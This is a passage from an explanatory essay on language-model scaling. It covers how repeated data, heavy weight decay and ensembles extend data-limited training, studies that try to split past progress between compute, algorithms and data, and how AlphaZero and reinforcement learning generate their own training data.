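Size and data may depend on each other more than the formula implies. In an additive formula, enlarging a model from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether it is trained on a billion tokens or a trillion. Videau and colleagues at Meta checked this against two sets of training runs, 538 in all, and found that increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. They raised the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power, between 0.31 and 0.45, which cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

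The derivation above still works for their formula, because the power applies to the whole sum. Their constants give exchange rates of 2.7 and 7.7 for the two sets of runs, so size replaces no more data than before, and possibly much less. On Chinchilla's own measurements and on computer code, the power was much closer to 1, the value at which the formula becomes additive. They also found that none of the runs was large enough to determine the floor, E, so the loss that no model could ever remove is much less certain than it appears from a figure like 1.69.

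### Training on the same text again

In these calculations the model trains on each token once. A developer who runs out of text can train on the same text again, and each complete pass is called an epoch. The formula counts a repeated token as new, so it overestimates how much repetition helps.

In 2023, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repeats are worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. To describe how repeats lose value, they replaced D with an effective amount of data:

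D′ = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of extra passes. Training for four epochs is equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much original data, and 16 epochs to about 10.5 times as much. Even endless repetition is equivalent to no more than 16 times as much. With Chinchilla's original constants, endless repetition would lower the best possible loss for the developer with one trillion tokens from 1.87 to about 1.77.

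This formula leaves out overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise after too many passes but expected that better settings could prevent it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty to Chinchilla's formula to account for it. In its simplest form the penalty is:

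P × R × N/U

P is a constant here. The penalty grows with extra passes and with parameters per unique token, so a larger model overfits sooner. In the experiments, each extra pass did more harm than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested their formula against Chinchilla's by training the model that each predicts is best for 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Chinchilla's formula, with repeated tokens counted as new, gives 700 million parameters and ten epochs. Theirs gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Making the model larger can therefore still be a better use of compute than repeating the data more times, up to a point.

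Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by looking up how much fresh text would have given each model the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new tokens after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

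On a fixed collection of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range tested, using more compute than that, whether for a larger model or more epochs, would make the model worse. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave much worse results than going through all of the text several times.

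### Why several models beat one

Chai and Xiong used the same training method throughout, so the limit they found may be partly due to that method. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model a developer could train with a fixed set of text, unlimited compute and freedom to tune the settings. They used 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 2,000 books.

With the usual settings, the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised the weight decay, the setting that pulls parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual value. This discourages a network from fitting every accident of its training text. The loss now fell steadily as the models grew, following this curve, with N in billions:

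L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit, so larger models had little to gain, even with better settings that stopped them from getting worse. Lovelace and colleagues likewise found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

The next improvement came from ensembles. Kim and colleagues trained several networks of the same size on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of examples, and averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters together reached a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single network of any size. For infinitely many networks of unlimited size, they extrapolated a loss of 3.17, which the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The best ensemble they trained, with five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed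 as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes. Suppose one network gives the correct next token a probability of 10 per cent and another gives it 40 per cent. Their losses are 2.30 and 0.92, or 1.61 on average. Averaging the two probabilities gives 25 per cent, for a loss of 1.39. The second network does better than the average on this token, but the first may do better on another. The loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the networks' average loss, and the gap grows as the networks disagree more. Networks that differ only in their random starting points are about equally good overall, so the ensemble usually beats every one of them.

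A single network twice as large takes as much compute as two small ones, but it has no other network's output to average out its mistakes, and it overfits more easily. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that each network may learn only some of the clues to an answer. Text often contains several such clues. For example, both the technical words in a passage and the names of people might reveal its subject. If either clue is enough for most of the training examples, one network may come to rely on the words and another on the names, while an ensemble uses both. This fits one of Kim and colleagues' less expected results. The best ensemble members had more epochs and less weight decay than the best single network, so each member overfits more, but in a different way from the others.

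Each network added to an ensemble helps less than the one before. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging M of them would remove a fraction 1 − 1/M of the random part of the error, so the second network would provide half of the possible gain and the next two together would add another quarter. Running an ensemble also takes M times as much compute as running one of its members. But when Kim and colleagues trained a single network of 300 million parameters on a mix of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight, it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

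*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) took this much further with a model of 1.8 billion parameters and only 100 million tokens. It saved computing power by collecting many ensemble members from each training run. Every two epochs, the learning rate falls until the network settles, the program saves a copy, and the learning rate jumps up again to push the network towards a different solution. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it. The program chooses how much weight to give each copy by testing them on unseen text.

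After 960 epochs in total, q0 did as well as a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much data. Most of that gain came from ordinary ensembling and heavy regularisation, since eight separately trained networks had already reached about 10 times with 256 epochs, compared with about 12 for q0 with the same number. The limit of 7 or 8.5 derived earlier assumes a single network trained on each token once, so it doesn't apply here. Kim and colleagues measured their 5.17 against a different and better-tuned baseline, so it isn't comparable with 12.9. Even a 12.9-fold saving is small compared with the gap between language models and people, who learn from many thousands of times less text.

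### Whether these gains hold at scale

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found savings of about the same size. Their fitted curves for the different methods also have nearly the same shape, so the savings would stay constant as the dataset grows. This evidence is encouraging but rather thin, because each curve was fitted to only four dataset sizes, the points on the ensemble curve are themselves extrapolations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 20,000 times as many tokens as the largest of these experiments.

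They also tested the method on a more practical problem by training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the usual settings averaged 39.2 per cent. Only about half of the ensemble's improvement over a standard run on 4 billion tokens came from ensembling, and the rest from better settings and repeating the data.

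The compute required is a bigger obstacle than the size of the saving. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out when a developer should train a second network instead of enlarging the first or adding epochs. With U different tokens, the second network becomes worthwhile at about:

C = 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9

For 100 million tokens, an ensemble becomes the best use of compute at 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is around 7,000 times the roughly 3 × 10^15 FLOP needed for a single compute-optimal pass over the same text, at 20 tokens per parameter. For ten trillion tokens, the threshold is about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is over 2,000 times a compute-optimal pass and about 140 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Baron and colleagues fitted their rule to datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so the figure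 for ten trillion could easily be wrong by a large factor.

On these numbers, the largest laboratories are unlikely to train ensembles on the whole web soon. Ensembling looks much more useful for small datasets, such as text in a less common language or a specialised technical field. For ten billion tokens, the threshold is 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost around $140,000 at the rate Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4.

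Some of q0's techniques may matter less than ensembling itself. In their early experiments, Baron and colleagues, who include three of q0's authors, found that having each copy learn from its predecessor made no meaningful difference, so they dropped it. Tuning weight decay is the improvement most likely to keep helping at larger scale, since it needs little extra compute once a developer knows how the best value changes with size. With tuned weight decay and ensembling, loss on 100 million tokens kept falling up to 10^20 FLOP, the largest budget tested, whereas with fixed settings and a single network it started rising after 10^19.

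### Small models trained past the optimum

Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Smaller models need less, so companies train them on far more text than the rule suggests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter.

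The re-fitted formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for that model, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 34 billion parameters and need less than a fifth of the training compute. But the smaller model uses about 5 × 10^10 fewer operations than the larger one on every token it processes, so it makes up for the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, which a popular model can easily process. These figures are rough, because Videau and colleagues found Chinchilla's formula least accurate at such extreme ratios of training tokens to parameters.

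Such a model is limited more by its size than by its data. Limited size adds 0.17 to its predicted loss and limited data only 0.03, so a larger model trained on the same text would be considerably better, while more text would hardly help. Even with unlimited data, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss could not get below 1.99, whereas a model with 70 billion parameters reaches 1.98 with one trillion tokens. Many models in use would improve with more parameters because their developers, to keep running costs down, stopped enlarging them well before they reached the limit set by data. Their room for improvement is therefore no evidence against that limit.

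It is harder to say where the largest models stand, because most of the best-documented ones are mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens for every parameter it uses at a time, but only 21 for every parameter it stores. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to ordinary networks, where the two parameter counts are the same.

### Small gains in accuracy and the length of tasks

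A fall in loss from 1.95 to 1.91 looks hardly worth ten times the compute. It may be worth much more to someone who wants a model to carry out long tasks. If a task takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, then the chance of finishing is p^n. The longest task that the model completes half of the time is:

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5 per cent accuracy the number rises to 138, and at 99.9 per cent to 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model complete a task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so that the models only had to carry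 out the steps. Larger models carried out many more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

The calculation, like LeCun's argument about long answers, doesn't account for recovery from mistakes, so agents that check their work can do better than it predicts. Agents can also do worse. Sinha and colleagues found that a model is more likely to make mistakes when the text it is working from contains its earlier ones.

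It is also unclear how much a small fall in average loss improves accuracy on each step. But if more parameters do reduce mistakes, enlarging a model can remain worthwhile long after its loss curve has begun to flatten. Fixed data still limit the gain, because accuracy that depends on loss must level off when the loss does. If even an infinitely large model trained on a given dataset would be only 99.5 per cent accurate on each step, enlarging a model that starts at 99 per cent can at most roughly double the length of the tasks it can complete.

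## How much of past progress came from each factor

A larger model trained on the same text soon stops improving, so compute alone can't explain a decade of steady progress. Several groups' estimates of how much each factor contributed range from "almost all compute" to "mostly data", partly because the groups measure different things and partly because there is often no single correct way to divide the credit.

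### What "algorithmic progress" includes

Compute is the easiest factor to measure, so forecasters tend to call any progress it doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objected to the name because the remainder includes better training text as well as new architectures and optimisers. Economists have the same problem with "productivity", their name for the growth that labour and capital don't explain, because it includes the effects of everything they didn't measure.

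### Why the order of counting matters

Even perfect measurements might not settle how to divide the credit. Suppose an old system answers 10 of 100 questions correctly. It answers 20 with ten times the compute, and 15 with a new design but the old compute. With both changes it answers 60, because the new design makes much better use of the extra compute.

The total gain is 50 questions. If we add the compute first, it accounts for 10 of them and the design for 40, so compute gets 20 per cent of the credit. If we add the design first, it accounts for only 5 and the compute for 45, so compute gets 90 per cent. Both orders are valid, but they give different shares because most of the gain comes from combining the two factors, and we credit that part to whichever one we add last.

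A common remedy is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages a factor's contribution over every possible order in which the factors could be added. Here it attributes 55 per cent of the progress to compute and 45 per cent to the design. This is a fair convention, but it hides that each change would have achieved little without the other.

In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide up the credit for progress in image recognition. According to Epoch AI, they gave about 45 per cent to compute, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to larger datasets. They also found that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress varied about tenfold depending on the performance target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, but it may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, if it can reach one at all.

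### Fitting a formula to published results

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted Wikipedia articles or Penn Treebank, a standard collection of older text. They took the form of Chinchilla's loss formula and assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as enlarging the model and the dataset by fixed percentages:

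effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

In the best fit to the results, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training would have become about 22,000 times as efficient from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounts for 58 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts equally.

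Compute played an even larger role when measured by Shapley values, which attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scale. Scale here includes the amount of text as well as the size of the model. In the comparison between a 2012 network and GPT-3, larger size accounted for 49 per cent of the improvement, more text for 32 per cent, better use of text for 17 per cent and better use of parameters for 2 per cent. Ho and colleagues can't tell whether "better use of text" means better text or better learning from the same text. Anson Ho, the lead author, later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the split between text and parameters.

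The 22,000-fold figure comes from compounding a yearly rate, and no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain near that size. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and more compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies a further problem. The formula unrealistically treats every developer in a given year as equally good. Suppose one developer has much better methods than its rivals and can lead with a modest dataset, while a weaker rival needs a huge dataset to keep up. More data will then seem to help very little in the published results, and the fit will attribute improvements that came from data to the passage of time. If the best developers also tend to have the most data, the error goes the other way. In a simulation in the paper, true progress of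 45 per cent a year appeared as 93 per cent in the first situation and 16.5 per cent in the second.

Some evidence supports the first. Researchers who train their own models with the method held fixed find an exponent on data, β, of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. The ratio suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated the yearly rate of progress about ninefold. Because progress compounds, a rate nine times lower would cut the total gain from a factor of 22,000 to a factor of about 3. That is almost certainly too low, since switching from older networks to transformers produced a larger gain on its own, even in small experiments. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

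### Removing innovations one at a time

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

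Most components had little effect. A newer activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input, saved a factor of 1.17. A better way of marking word order saved 1.44, and the optimiser AdamW saved 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent. Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it saved 1.87. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

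The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual figures implies that using four older components would make the transformer 3.55 times less efficient, but the measured difference was only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in the original car because the other parts weren't designed for it, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine improved performance.

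The full change from an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, to a modern transformer brought a 7.9-fold gain. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better datasets and better tokenisers raises the gain to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' total is roughly 290 times larger than that.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The part of the loss that training can remove shrank in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.089 for a transformer built from older components. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to:

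C^(0.089/0.067) = C^1.33

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute C as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 2023 compute levels, about 10^22 FLOP, replacing LSTMs with transformers improved training efficiency by an estimated factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla, added a further factor of 3.7, and this benefit also grows at large scale. The other changes counted added a combined factor of 2.6, for an estimated total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefits grow with compute account for 88 per cent of that total.

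The total is much less certain than that share. The LSTM runs reached only about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure comes from extending a fitted line by five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25 per cent in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The abstract Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 gives 6,930, twice the figure in the newest version of the paper. Few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The estimate of 3.7 for rebalancing also assumes that developers followed the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues, which is unclear for many models.

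If the advantage does grow with compute, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress can be very misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) gives an example in which everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage is ten times as large at the scale of 2025, the measured algorithmic progress grows by a further factor of ten, although nobody has improved an algorithm since the switch. A reader replied that Ho and colleagues had models from different years with similar compute, which should in principle have exposed the mistake, but agreed that the data were very noisy.

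Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency gains depend greatly on which model is used for comparison. For a series of ever-larger transformers that use mixtures of experts, efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers.

Crediting the factor of 352 to architecture or to compute is therefore a matter of convention. The extra compute would have achieved much less without the transformer, which would itself have been a useful but modest improvement at the earlier scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law implies for hardware. Small developers thus benefited much less from these algorithms than large ones did.

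### Crossing recipes with datasets

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test datasets, but Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

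Researchers trained small models on combinations of datasets and training recipes from different years, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Loss would have been a poor measure because it depends on the text a model was trained on. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

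To see whether the gains from better recipes and better datasets depend on each other, Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. The sum of one number for each recipe and one for each dataset explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of the remaining 12 per cent must be noise, since they trained each combination only once. They concluded that the gains are mostly independent.

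Patel and Han's compute figures fit this less well. If the gains were independent, the two together would cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But the combined gain they measured was 1.57 times a year, which comes to only 15 times over six years. The split therefore depends on which factor we count first, as in the invented example. On a logarithmic scale, data get 92 per cent of the credit if we count them first and 52 per cent if we count them second. Data get more of the credit either way, though "three times as important" is too precise.

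The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. A programming test might well have reversed the result.

Data may matter less for large models, partly because large networks cope better with unfiltered text, as Mohri and colleagues found. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and leading developers train on so much text that they would have to repeat a small, clean dataset dozens of times. Most of the newer datasets are selections from the same web archive, so developers can't keep improving them indefinitely by filtering.

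Architecture may also matter more at larger scales. Patel and Han note that much of the work on architecture made large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. These problems don't arise in small models, so experiments with small models don't measure the benefit of solving them.

Patel and Han's result is easier to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' than it first appears. Both experiments find that better designs brought only a modest gain at small scale, once the change from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction are excluded. Patel and Han's grid leaves out the first because it begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. It leaves out the second because they chose the best balance of model size and data for every combination.

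### Comparing developers

Mertens and colleagues, who credited compute with 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, tried to separate what the whole field learned from what individual companies kept to themselves. Apart from a constant, they modelled each score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, as:

log-odds of score = 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

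The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where scores change slowly. Models from late 2024 and early 2025 scored 0.69 higher on this scale than models from around early 2023 with the same compute and developer. Using ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so progress shared across developers raised scores as much as using about 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute.

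In the regression across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the differences in score and the developer about 14 per cent, while nearly half remained unexplained. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much from its compute as one near the bottom.

Compute accounts for most of the progress at the frontier. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the best score in the data rose from 30 to 85 per cent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to company methods. The remaining −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 scored lower than these three factors would predict.

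This depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, compute would account for about 2.2 of the 2.5 with the same coefficient, which is still the largest contribution but no longer more than the whole gain. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute dominated when they left out all models with estimates from that source.

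Efficiency matters much more for a fixed and fairly low score. The compute that major developers needed to reach 15 per cent on the exam, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Part of such gains can come from distillation, as Epoch AI notes in its discussion of software progress, because the usual count includes the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used for the larger model that taught it.

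### Estimates from a capability index

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, until models reach the top scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. To estimate how many points extra compute adds when nothing else changes, the paper uses Meta's Llama models, because each generation comes in several sizes trained with the same methods and data.

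On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Leading models improved by a further 0.297 points a year that compute didn't explain. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to the first number, which comes from only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of 4 times a year, with an interval of 1 to 10. Using Llama 3.1 gives 20 times a year (7 to 50), and Ho, Denain and colleagues don't know why that generation differs. The method also counts better data as efficiency and assumes that gains are the same at every scale.

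Simpler methods, such as comparing the compute used by two similarly capable models, can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

The table compares yearly gains in efficiency. Brackets show intervals where the studies or Epoch AI's review give them. The yearly figure for Mertens and colleagues comes from their 7.5-fold gain over about 1.6 years.

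| Study | Measure of performance | Period | Gain per year | Counts better data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on fixed texts | 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | In part |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | No |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy tests, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | Yes |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | In part |
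| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Index of 38 benchmarks | to 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | Yes |

Anson Ho's best guess in 2026 was that efficiency rose 10 times a year, including improvements in later training stages, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He finds this hard to explain by architecture. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs aren't very different. He thinks better data and gains that grow with compute both contributed, but isn't sure they explain the whole increase. He also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data could explain more easily than designs that need larger runs.

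### Millidge, Byrnes and the Gundlach team

Millidge thinks few truly algorithmic improvements in recent years had a massive effect. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and the final adjustments. He adds that both depend heavily on the right data. He thinks minor changes to attention, mixtures of experts and optimisers matter far less than better datasets.

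Byrnes largely agrees. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer itself, come to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which by early 2026 could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from using the hardware better and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to be plausible and didn't measure them, so many other combinations that multiply to 600 would fit equally well.

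Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce the usable share of their peak speed from 60 to 40 per cent. If engineers then restore that share to 60 per cent, they may report a 1.5-fold gain. But anyone measuring the company's compute would already have counted those chips at full efficiency.

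One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, while models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used about 15 others, including a version of the Muon optimiser. The reader estimated that this optimiser gave about a twofold gain. A member of the Gundlach team replied that the later innovations were important but outside the scope of their paper, which covered only 2012 to mid-2023, the period that Ho and colleagues had studied. Byrnes raised his estimate to tenfold partly in response to such comments.

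The same reader pointed to Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, which matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The reader took this as a sign of undisclosed methods. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books as the other models. Published results can't rule out either explanation, because no one trained Gopher's design on the other models' data.

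Much of the apparent conflict comes from using different measures, and both sides can be right about what they measure. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain reductions in loss, and Byrnes points out that better training data help only slightly with predicting a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. Millidge is talking about exams and practical tasks, where a dataset full of worked mathematics can help enormously.

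Some improvements can't be credited to data or algorithms alone. Another reader of Byrnes's post brought up AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, whose algorithm produced its own training data by playing games against itself. Similarly, practice tasks for reinforcement learning did little to improve language models until developers had a training method that could use them.

### An experiment that could separate them

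Studies using different methods have consistently found that compute at the frontier has grown more than efficiency, and that most individual changes to the transformer have saved less than a factor of two. They also agree that better data has raised exam scores a great deal, at least in small models. Their estimates of these effects differ at the scale of today's leading models, where nobody has published a controlled comparison.

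Such a comparison would extend Patel and Han's grid upwards, for example to 10^22 FLOP, and add an LSTM to the recipes. It would tune each combination separately and measure loss on several fixed collections of text as well as scores on varied exams. At the price Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4's compute, training 49 models at that scale would cost about $480,000. Tuning and repeated runs could easily raise that to several million, which is a lot for a university but very little for a leading developer.

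If Patel and Han's doubts are right, the factor of 12 for data would shrink as models grow. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the LSTM would fall further behind on every dataset, while the gap between old and new transformers would stay small. If Millidge is right, newer data would still give even the largest models a large advantage on exams, though perhaps not in loss.

A compute-optimal model trained with 10^22 FLOP needs about 180 billion tokens, which means 20 passes through the roughly 9 billion tokens of an older dataset such as OpenWebText. A poor result could then reflect either worse text or too little of it. To tell these apart, the researchers would also have to train a model on a 9-billion-token sample of the newest dataset, repeated 20 times.

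## Whether compute can make up for missing data

A larger network can make up for only part of the missing training data, but developers can also use compute to produce new data. The clearest success is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by training on games it played against itself, without any human games.

### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a program that starts with random parameters and plays against itself. For any position, its network gives a probability for each move, p, and a guess at the final result, v. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried. The simulations produce better move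 probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules give the true result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces this error, along with a term that keeps the parameters small:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part teaches the network to predict who will win. The second teaches it to immediately pick out the moves that took 800 simulations to find. A better network makes the next round of simulations more accurate, so the program can keep improving on its own play.

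This can begin from random moves because some simulations reach the end of a game, where the rules determine the result. The network first learns to evaluate positions just before checkmate. Simulations from slightly earlier positions can then use those evaluations, so the network becomes accurate on earlier and earlier positions.

AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours on about 5,000 of Google's AI chips and produced 44 million games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. After all nine hours, it won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest. During training, it also found the twelve most popular human openings on its own.

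DeepMind did give AlphaZero some knowledge. It matched the network's layout to the board and adjusted the amount of random exploration to the usual number of legal moves. Above all, it supplied the complete rules, which AlphaZero used to work out the position after each move, to tell when a game was over and to score it. AlphaZero therefore had a perfect simulator and an exact score, and could use both millions of times, with little compute for each use.

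Everything human games show about good chess already follows from the rules. The games record what other players worked out, and with enough compute AlphaZero could work it out again. Most subjects don't have rules this complete. No program can calculate from known rules how patients will respond to a new drug, so somebody has to give the drug to patients. AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

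### How reinforcement learning produces data

Patel regards reinforcement learning on language models as a way of producing data, and it works on the same principle. In a typical setup, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

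If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 81 per cent when p is one in ten but 1.6 per cent when p is one in a thousand. More compute allows more attempts, but if p is one in a trillion, no developer can run enough of them to make a success likely.

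Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time made little progress for 40 training steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned to, and neither did models that the researchers had first trained to avoid the quotation.

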